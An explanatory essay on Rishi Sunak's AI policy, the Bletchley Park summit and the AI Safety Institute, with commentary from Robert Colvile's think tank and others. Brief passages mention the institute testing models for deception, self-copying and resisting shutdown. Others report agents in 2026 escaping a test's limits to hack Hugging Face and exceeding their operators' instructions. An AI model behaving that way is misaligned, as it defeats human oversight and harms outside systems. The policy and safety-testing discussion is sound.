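# Robert Colvile on Rishi Sunak's AI policy and the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

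## What did Sunak's government do about AI, and who is Robert Colvile?

Robert Colvile is a British political columnist. In 2017 he became director of the Centre for Policy Studies (CPS), a free-market think tank in London. Rishi Sunak was the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024. Colvile's view of Sunak's AI policy is of interest because Colvile helped write the programme on which the party had last won a general election. There is little openly accessible material on what he thinks about that policy.

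According to his website, Colvile spent ten years at The Daily Telegraph, eventually running the comment pages, and was news director of BuzzFeed UK during the 2015 election campaign. He then wrote freelance about politics and technology before taking charge of CapX, the CPS's online comment site. After the 2017 election he moved to the think tank itself, staying on as editor-in-chief of CapX, and in June 2020 he began a weekly political column in The Sunday Times. His book *The Great Acceleration* (Bloomsbury, 2016) is about why life keeps getting faster and the consequences, in fields from pop music to high-frequency trading. In July 2026 The Spectator reported in *Liam Halligan to run Thatcher's think tank* (2026) that the economist Liam Halligan would succeed Colvile as director, though Colvile would remain involved.

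Keith Joseph and Margaret Thatcher founded the CPS in 1974, the year before she became Conservative leader, and it has stayed close to the party. In *Ex-DfE adviser Lehain becomes think tank head of education*, an article for the trade paper Schools Week, Whittaker wrote that it still had an influential role in Conservative policymaking. In 2019 Colvile took leave from the think tank to write the party's election manifesto with Munira Mirza and Rachel Wolf. According to the Civitas Institute's *Robert Colvile*, a short biography, the manifesto contained a range of CPS policies; Colvile puts the number in the dozens. Sunak governed with the majority that the party won on that manifesto. Colvile therefore has a stake in the party's record, which is relevant when he writes about a Conservative government but doesn't indicate what he thinks about AI.

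### The white paper of March 2023

Sunak's domestic AI policy began with a white paper, a document setting out government plans. Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March 2023 and opened a twelve-week consultation on it. Ministers believed that British law already dealt with many of the risks. The Equality Act can apply to discriminatory algorithms, data protection law requires fair handling of personal data, and product safety law covers some goods that contain AI. But businesses had complained that the rules had overlaps and gaps, and small firms could least spare the time to work out which ones applied.

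The government responded with five principles for every sector of the economy. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. They should be transparent and explainable to a degree that matches the risk. They should be fair, meaning they should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. There should be clear lines of accountability from design through to use. People harmed by an AI decision should be able to contest it, although the government said it would create no new rights or routes to redress at that stage.

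Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had. The government gave the example of an imaginary recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants and may mark down groups that employers have passed over in the past. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, would work with the employment regulators on joint guidance. This might tell the company how to check for bias, what to ask of its software suppliers and how to let applicants challenge a result. The government ruled out a new AI regulator, arguing that it would conflict with the work of existing expert bodies.

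Ministers also chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They declined to label whole sectors or types of system as high risk. For example, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery in a power station is low risk, even though the power station is critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs less oversight than a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Regulators would also consider what would be lost by not using AI where it could help.

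None of this had the force of law. The government issued the principles as guidance and expected to add a statutory duty for regulators to have "due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed. Under this fairly light duty, a regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers reserved the right not to introduce the duty if the voluntary arrangement worked. Some regulators had already told ministers that they had no statutory basis for considering the principles.

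The argument against early legislation was that it would burden companies and quickly become outdated. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in a review that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. Instead of passing a law, the government planned a central team of officials to keep a register of AI risks, look for new ones and check whether this approach was working. It also promised a "sandbox", in which regulators would directly help firms get new products to market.

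One of the white paper's three stated objectives was to strengthen Britain's position as a global leader in AI, alongside growth and public trust. Donelan presented the freedom to write a separate British rulebook as a benefit of leaving the European Union. The white paper gave little space to existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. It appeared in a box about the central team's duties, as an example of a risk with high impact and low probability.

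### Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023

Seven months later the prime minister was talking about that risk himself. In April 2023 he and Donelan had announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team with an initial £100 million. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the week before the AI safety summit he had called, Sunak explained the government's concerns at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

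In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the most unlikely and extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the statement, signed earlier that year by hundreds of AI experts, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious and the developers themselves were giving the warning.

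Sunak's answer was "not to rush to regulate" AI. He favoured innovation by default, and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that people did not yet fully understand. But he thought the state had to act, because only the companies building the models were testing them, those companies were competing to build the best ones fastest, and only governments could properly assess a threat to national security. The government would therefore learn to test the models itself, through a new AI Safety Institute.

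Testing by the state served both aims of the policy. It let ministers act on extreme risks while they held back from legislation at home, and it gave Britain something to offer other countries, since Sunak promised to make the institute's work available to the world. He also argued that if Britain led the world in safe AI, it would attract more of the jobs and investment that the technology would bring.

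### The summit at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill named Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, among the political figures who attended. China also attended. Sunak had acknowledged beforehand that some people wanted to exclude it, but said that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

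On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or a failure to keep the models in line with human intentions. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also affirmed that the companies building such models had an especially strong responsibility for the models' safety.

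The commitments were modest. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, each according to its own circumstances and laws. They would support an international network of research on frontier safety and meet again in 2024. They "encouraged" developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The text contains no limits on what anyone may build and no penalties. The governments also asked countries to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, using the vocabulary of the British white paper.

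A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the European Union, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as backing tests of new models both before and after release. China is not on the list. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called the result a landmark agreement and said governments and companies would test new models together before release. In the more guarded written statement, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and recognise that they have a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen.

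The countries at the summit also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the group that would write it. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, but the AI report would make no policy recommendations. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

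Participants also discussed stricter measures but put them off to those later meetings. Several suggested that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law. Another proposal was for governments to treat a model as dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe. A third was for governments to test models early in training.

### What the AI Safety Institute was to do

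The government turned the Taskforce into the institute in the same week. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the Taskforce, became the institute's chair, and the Taskforce's researchers became its first staff. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced models, carry out basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

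The institute was to begin its evaluations in four areas. It would test how much a model might help someone trying to cause harm, for instance with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon. It would also examine harms to society, such as biased outputs, manipulation or damage to democratic institutions. Testers would attack the safeguards around a model to find out how easily they broke. Finally, the institute would assess the risk of losing control of a model by looking for abilities such as deceiving a human operator, copying itself without help, or adapting to attempts to stop it.

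The AI Safety Institute had little legal power. The government said that it was not a regulator and would not determine regulation, certify models as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release them. Its founding paper gave it no power to demand a model from a company. Access depended on a pledge that leading developers had made to the Taskforce, and the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. At Bletchley, the companies present agreed to deepen that access, and the institute later confirmed in an account of its methods that it would assess models before and after deployment.

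Ministers found it easier to promise the institute money than powers. They undertook to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, as long as it was still needed, and gave the institute priority use of public computing facilities for AI research, including the Isambard-AI cluster in Bristol. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*, and is now part of the Cabinet Office.

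### The 2024 response

The UK government responded to the consultation on the white paper in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It kept the five principles but did not put them into law. Many respondents had pointed to the benefits of a legal duty on regulators, but the government promised only to keep the question under review. It asked regulators, including the Bank of England, the communications regulator Ofcom and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. Each was to set out the risks in its sector and whether it had the skills to deal with them. The government provided £10 million to help regulators build those skills and said it would look for gaps in their legal powers.

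The larger change was that the government now argued for "targeted binding requirements" on the small number of organisations that develop the most capable general-purpose systems, to make them accountable for safety. Regulating AI by use, sector by sector, is difficult when people can put a single model to almost any use, and the government accepted that such models posed a particular challenge to its approach. It wrote that every country would ultimately need to legislate on AI, once governments understood the risks better. For the present it preferred voluntary measures, and it kept to Sunak's position at the Royal Society that legislation would wait until ministers were confident it was right.

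## What have Colvile and his think tank said about this policy?

Robert Colvile has made no openly accessible statement on the white paper, the Bletchley Park summit, the AI Safety Institute or Britain's bid to lead the world on AI. The Spectator's list of his articles includes nothing on them. He may have discussed them in his Sunday Times column, which is open only to subscribers.

Colvile did write about AI itself seven years before the summit, in *Dancing with robots* (2016), a review for The Spectator of three books on thinking machines. He wrote that AI was "seeping into" the world and promised better medical diagnoses and devices, while people grew more alarmed about what it might do, especially to jobs. He was wary of forecasts, citing among others the American computing pioneer Herbert Simon, who announced in 1960 that machines would probably match the brain's problem-solving within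 ten years. He also credited the academic Margaret Boden with explaining AI's limits clearly, including the obstacles to a self-aware machine that would wipe out humanity. But he allowed that the latest predictions might prove more accurate than Simon's, and that machines might start to "take the lead" surprisingly soon.

In a 2020 review of another book, Colvile wrote that the speeding-up he had described in *The Great Acceleration*, published six years before ChatGPT came out, was "on balance a good thing". He did not discuss regulation in the review. Someone who thinks the speeding-up is good could still want the government to test powerful models for dangers, as Sunak did, or could think the tests a waste of money.

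### The Centre for Policy Studies report

The CPS took a position while Colvile was its director. On 12 October, three weeks before the summit, it published the report *Regulating artificial intelligence*, in which its head of tech, Matthew Feeney (2023), challenged common warnings about AI, from economic upheaval to the destruction of civilisations. One catalogue names Josh Coupland as the author, but its entry comes from the CPS's web announcement, which Coupland probably posted. The argument is Feeney's and is not evidence of what Colvile thinks.

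In the announcement, the CPS accepted that science-fiction stories about AI's destructive power were popular but called them "overblown". Feeney accepted that AI could do damage and that some safety regulation was necessary, but he asked ministers to weigh the damage against what he saw as huge benefits. He had already discussed the fears on the CapX podcast *AI-pocalypse now?*, whose hosts invited him after Elon Musk and others signed an open letter about AI. The hosts distinguished the idea of a super-intelligent machine making humanity obsolete from more prosaic worries about lost jobs and disinformation.

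Feeney thought Britain should persuade its partners to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. He gave the example of deepfakes, AI-made images, recordings or videos that pass for real. Under this approach, the law might punish someone who used a deepfake to defraud a pensioner, but it would not restrict the software that made it. The government had already adopted this principle at home in the white paper, so Feeney was in effect asking Sunak to promote it abroad.

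A second podcast, CapX's *The big AI debate*, featured Feeney and Connor Axiotes, who led on risk policy at the Adam Smith Institute, also a free-market think tank. One guest thought that talking about "AI policy" was about as useful as talking about "electricity policy", since the term covers everything from discriminatory algorithms to machines as intelligent as people. The comparison helps to explain the appeal of regulating uses, because kettles and pacemakers need different rules. But governments also license power stations and inspect nuclear ones very closely, because an accident there would harm people whatever the electricity was for. People who want to regulate AI models directly make much the same argument about the companies that train them.

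Feeney also proposed a safety charter and prediction markets, which he thought would make AI safer and calm the public without burdening consumers. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that would pay £1 sells for 5p, the traders as a group think the event has about a 5% chance. Ministers could use such a market to see early on whether, for instance, an AI-assisted cyber-attack was likely to shut down a hospital within the year. It would be much less useful for estimating the risk of human extinction, because traders could not collect their winnings and so would have no reason to bet on it.

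He set out what he wanted from the summit in a "Blueprint for Bletchley". The CPS saw the meeting as a chance for Britain to lead on regulation and to show the companies building the next generation of AI that they were welcome. Feeney warned that heavy rules on new uses would stifle innovation and damage Sunak's ambition to make the country an AI hub. He got part of what he wanted. The governments at Bletchley supported pro-innovation regulation, but their warning of catastrophic harm was about the technology itself.

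That emphasis annoyed others on the right. The day after the summit, Kuszynski (2023) complained in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, an article for ConservativeHome, that it had abandoned real-world concerns for stories about an AI apocalypse. Before the summit, Gill had noted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that critics disliked its focus on doom and its narrow guest list.

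### Overregulation and the risk of missing out

The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), another free-market think tank, was more worried about what the government might do next than about what it had done. Matthew Lesh, its director of public policy, responded to Sunak's speech the same day in *AI overregulation risks human progress* (2023). He welcomed Sunak's refusal to rush into regulation. He said AI could bring self-driving cars, better diagnosis and personalised learning, but excessive precautionary rules could slow this down, put off foreign investors and turn Britain into an "AI backwater". He accepted that safety measures would be necessary "to tackle specific problems as they arise", but objected to fear mongering, which he thought could destroy a young industry.

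Mark Littlewood, then the IEA's director general, predicted in an article for The Times that Britain would begin with a fairly balanced approach and then become steadily more averse to risk through a "ratchet effect". This might stifle innovation while doing little or nothing for safety. He based the prediction on the government's recent treatment of other technology. The IEA excerpted the article in *The UK risks leading the world in overregulating tech* (2023).

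The ratchet has moved slowly on AI legislation. Sunak's ministers came round to the idea of binding requirements in February 2024, and Labour promised binding regulation of the leading developers in its manifesto that year. But in 2026 Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still urging Labour to keep that promise.

Sebastian Payne, director of the centre-right think tank Onward, shared the worry about excessive caution but wanted more from the state. In *Fearmongering about AI risks holding British business back*, written for The i Paper between Sunak's speech and the summit, he argued that missing out on AI might be as big a risk as the technology itself. He described ministers and officials as split between "doomsters", who feared that people would lose control of a superior intelligence, and optimists, who thought too much caution was the greater danger, and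 Sunak was trying to speak to both.

Much of Payne's case was about public services. He thought the NHS could survive an ageing population only by reducing the demands on it, and he expected AI to help by diagnosing heart conditions and cancers. He thought AI could also speed up tedious work in the benefits system and in immigration cases. To make this possible, he wanted tax changes that would bring more capital to AI start-ups, a better visa system for researchers, and national computing power that start-ups could use. He also wanted regulators to spend less time on long roundtable discussions and more on quick exchanges with AI developers.

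Payne called more oversight of AI development "essential", and said that advanced AI in the hands of bad actors would be a real risk to democracy. His historical comparison also supports caution. He recalled that Alan Turing had warned against using decoded German messages too freely, in case the enemy realised the British had broken the code. He also noted that Bletchley Park's work reached the rest of Whitehall only gradually.

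### Can an unlikely catastrophe justify early action?

Even if the CPS was right that the popular stories about AI are overblown, it might still be worth paying to prevent a catastrophe. Steven Poole, reviewing books on AI for The Spectator, compared the danger to a big asteroid strike, which is unlikely but could cause an extinction. If AI had a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, and a policy that cut the risk by a tenth would save 80,000 on average. An opponent of the policy would have to show that the chance was far smaller, that the policy would not reduce it, or that the policy would cost more than it was worth.

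Lesh prefers to deal with problems as they arise, but that does not answer the objection. The approach suits a biased recruitment tool, because a court can award the victims compensation and the company can correct the software, but nobody could correct a mistake that had caused human extinction.

He also scorned the warnings themselves. In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Death by AI*, an extract from an article for City AM, he wrote of developers and experts who wanted politicians to follow their "regulatory diktats" so that humanity would survive. He contrasted their "narrative of woes" with the good that ChatGPT was already doing, such as spotting a dog's blood condition that vets had missed. That is a fair point about the chatbots of 2023, but it is weak evidence about the dangers of more capable systems.

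Lesh's scepticism has some support among the people who gave the warnings. The astronomer Martin Rees signed the statement on extinction that Sunak quoted, but he later explained that a super-intelligent takeover was not his main worry (Durrani, 2023, *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science*).

Phillips (2023), however, described in *Mind games*, an article for The Spectator, conversations that he and his team had with AI researchers while he was an adviser in Downing Street. Researchers at technology companies believed they were much closer to superintelligent AI than the public debate suggested, and some were frightened by what they were releasing. A government that hears this from the people building the systems has good reason to find out whether they are right, even though experts have been wrong about this before, as Simon was in 1960.

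Littlewood's ratchet is a better reply to the asteroid argument. Regulation that does nothing for safety is worthless however terrible the catastrophe would be, and it may lead to deaths by delaying medical tools of the kind Lesh and Payne described. But this is an argument against rules that hold products back. The AI Safety Institute could not block a release, so it was unlikely to delay a cancer scanner, and Lesh did not criticise it in his response to Sunak's speech announcing it. An unlikely catastrophe is a good reason for a modest measure such as testing, but a weaker reason for a licensing system that might keep useful products off the market for years.

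The objection applies more strongly to Feeney's advice to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone. A developer could lose control of a model while still testing it, before any customer had used it, and a law on uses would then come too late. Fear of losing control is now part of ordinary politics. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reports a warning from Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. A politician's alarm is weak evidence about a technology, but Ritchie makes the stronger argument that the case for regulating models relied heavily on hypothetical capabilities in 2024, when the best systems could barely search the web by themselves, and that AI has since become powerful enough to need regulation in its own right.

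## Did Britain gain the global AI role that Sunak sought?

Britain gained part of the role Sunak sought. In June 2023 he said he wanted to make the country the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. A global role could mean bringing governments together, testing the most powerful models or building an AI industry. Britain has done best at testing, although its access to new models depends on American companies and the American government. It can bring governments together, but it has not persuaded them to accept binding limits. Its AI industry is much smaller than America's, and expensive electricity is holding it back.

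### Bringing governments together

The idea of a summit predated Sunak's government. A House of Lords committee had proposed holding one in London by the end of 2019. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international meeting on governing AI.

A week before the summit, Gill praised Sunak for trying but doubted that Britain could lead the world when it had not yet settled its own rules. He wondered whether a prime minister with perhaps less than a year left in office had the stature to do it. He thought the gamble would have succeeded if, three years later, Britain was at the forefront of an international network like the climate panel and setting the global agenda.

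Afterwards Gill thought the results were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. But he also thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leadership, and that its influence might already have peaked. Most of the leading companies were American, and China had greater economic power. He advised Britain to aim for an influential place in the discussions.

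The three years are now up, and Britain has the network, which is about half of Gill's test. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), reports that the institute brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with advisers nominated by more than thirty governments. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help.

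Britain has found it harder to set the agenda. It co-chaired the next summit, in Seoul, where companies including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI promised to adopt plans for keeping risks tolerable. These promises were voluntary, and China did not sign the governments' declaration. Ritchie and colleagues think Britain has limited leverage because it lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

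### Was the summit too narrow?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He admitted that the agreements lacked detail and called Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk "silly". But he thought the alternative to Bletchley was no meeting at all. Governments had held no such conversation when engineers were building the internet, and people now suffer cyber-attacks and other online harms as a result. He suggested that "conference" would have been a better word than "summit", since nobody was going to leave with a binding agreement.

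Martin backed Sunak's decision to invite China. He agreed with the critics that the group involved was too small, and expected countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil to demand a greater say. He also worried that new regulation might protect the existing big technology companies from competitors.

Martin also shared some of the critics' unease about the focus on distant risks. Governments had once worked hard to prevent a "Cyber 9/11", a threat that turned out to be almost non-existent, while paying less attention to flaws in ordinary software that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that talk of extinction could divert effort in the same way. He preferred to treat AI as a set of separate, manageable problems, because protecting workers from disruption has little in common with keeping humans in control of weapons.

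Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, explained its focus on safety to MPs on 8 November 2023. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records his argument, which was mainly about timing. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have received ten to a hundred times that investment. More money tended to produce more capable models, but even the developers could not predict what a new one could do. By default, a very broad range of people could then use it, including some who wished others harm.

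He rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks because he thought twelve months was a long time in AI. He also counted bias as a safety risk. At the summit, the institute demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when the question included hints that the person asking was working class. But he acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, so the critics were right about its emphasis.

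Clifford was judging an event that he had helped to organise. He has since accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, criticised the move in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to the AI minister. She saw a conflict of interest because Clifford also chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research.

Clifford was right about the timing. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents had also taken serious actions that their operators did not intend. Martin's warning about wasted effort may still hold for the risk of human extinction, but he too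 expected AI to make cyber-attacks larger and more advanced.

### Burnham's call for an agreement

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". He will host their summit in Manchester that November, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

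The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the agreement. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

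Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. He read parts of it to the committee, and Byrne, one of the MPs present, published the exchange (2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They shared Burnham's fear that AI could outrun human control, but were "highly uncertain" about it. Burnham gave Sunak credit for founding the institute, which he called "a global asset".

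The main obstacle is the United States. In September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could act as an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain can put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, but an agreement without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over the leading developers.

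Andrew Orlowski thinks Burnham should not be seeking a global role in AI. In spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), he accused the prime minister of panicking about a technology that does not exist. He compared talk of a "tipping point" to the language of climate campaigners, who in his view use it to get policies into law without proper scrutiny. He also thought leading the world in regulation appealed to British politicians' vanity.

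Orlowski is right that an emergency can be an excuse for skipping debate, and governments could negotiate a compact with much less scrutiny than Parliament gives a bill. But most of Burnham's guardrails would be useful even if superintelligent AI never arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Quick reporting and outside checks would help with such incidents.

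### Testing the most powerful models

Sunak's government gave the institute far more money than the European Union or the United States gave its own equivalent. The institute also hired well from the leading companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but found that this one moved as quickly as a start-up. Anthropic submits models to the institute, so Clark knows its work first-hand but may also have a reason to speak well of it.

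Clifford told MPs how the access worked in 2023. The companies agreed not to train any future version of a model on the testers' questions, so that a model could not learn from an expert's attempts to misuse it. The government did not ask for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it thought testers needed only the kind of access that the public would have. Such access would reveal little about what a company did with a model internally before release, which MPs now regard as a serious gap.

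Labour kept the institute, under its new name, and gave it more money. Its record is strong. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Other countries' institutes use Inspect, its free testing software. Earlier in 2026, it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. However, it has also had problems, and was among the organisations that reported agents exceeding their instructions that summer.

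But the institute still has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). For the second time in a month, Anthropic had declined to submit a model, as Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

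The Trump administration then changed its mind, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute regained its access after 17 days. The interruption was short, but it resulted from a US decision in which Britain had no formal say. Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that the testing agreement was not a law and that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

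In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation by AI companies was not enough. The MPs praised the institute but identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal right to test models or power to halt a release. They noted that companies were not obliged to disclose incidents, or to act when the institute thought a model more dangerous than they did. Ritchie and colleagues had already proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

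A law would work better against a reluctant company than against a reluctant White House. If Parliament had banned companies from releasing leading models in Britain until the institute had tested them, an American developer could still have obeyed both governments in September by delaying its British release. British users would have waited longer, and the institute would still not have had the model. A law requiring companies to report accidents would be more useful, since a developer that already has British customers would find it harder to avoid.

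Even full access would not guarantee safety. The institute's directors told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Sunak's later views

Sunak still prefers the voluntary system. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he told Olson at a conference in November 2025 (*ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, 2025). He argued that companies such as OpenAI were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models. The White House interrupted that testing ten months later. His view is also hard to reconcile with his own government's statement in February 2024 that every country would eventually need to legislate.

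Sunak now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic is one of the companies the institute tests and a new law would bind, so he has an interest in the question. He was already reluctant to legislate as prime minister, so the job doesn't prove that his opinion is insincere.

In an interview with Elliott (2026), *Rishi Sunak On AI*, Sunak said of AI, "I wish I had done more on it." He regretted not speaking to the country more about the coming changes and how to make them work for families and public services; he was not asking for stricter rules. He worried that AI might destroy jobs faster than it created them, because it was spreading so quickly and affected so many kinds of work at once. He thought AI should be one of a prime minister's three main priorities.

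### Building an AI industry

Sunak told Elliott that a country does not have to invent a technology to benefit most from it. His example was the printing press, which was invented in Mainz, Germany, but benefited the Dutch more. He attributed this to their lack of censorship and guilds and their more advanced financial markets. He wants Britain to win the race for "everyday AI". That is a more modest ambition than the one in the white paper, where Donelan wrote of making the country an "AI superpower".

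Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) similarly advises Britain to aim for enough computing power at home to run AI for critical purposes, rather than try to out-build the United States or China.

Even that requires data centres. Britain had 1.8 gigawatts of operating capacity in 2025, according to The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), and in February 2026 it was on course to miss its target of 6 gigawatts suitable for AI by 2030. Individual American companies were building 5-gigawatt sites, each with nearly three times Britain's 2025 capacity.

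Energy is the biggest problem. In February The Spectator put British industry's energy costs at four times the American level. In July Cavanaugh and Singer put industrial electricity prices at three times the American level, and reported that some data-centre projects faced waits of fifteen years for a grid connection. About 80% of the country's operating data-centre capacity was in London. Clifford, who also wrote Labour's AI plan, said that Britain was still the most expensive place in Europe to run an AI data centre.

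Investors have still promised a lot of money. By February 2026 the government had announced five "AI growth zones" with about £36 billion of private investment between them. A £150 billion American technology package, announced during Trump's state visit, was reportedly on hold by July. The government's £500 million fund for British AI companies had invested nothing by February, though start-ups designing new chips have since received public money.

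These figures all date from after Sunak left office, so he deserves only a little of the credit or blame for them. His argument that leadership on safety would attract jobs has better support in the small industry of firms that check whether AI systems work safely and as intended. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the summit and the institute with helping to create a British sector that employs 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks the sector could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. But some of those jobs would exist without Sunak, because Faculty, one of the firms they name, was in business years before the summit.
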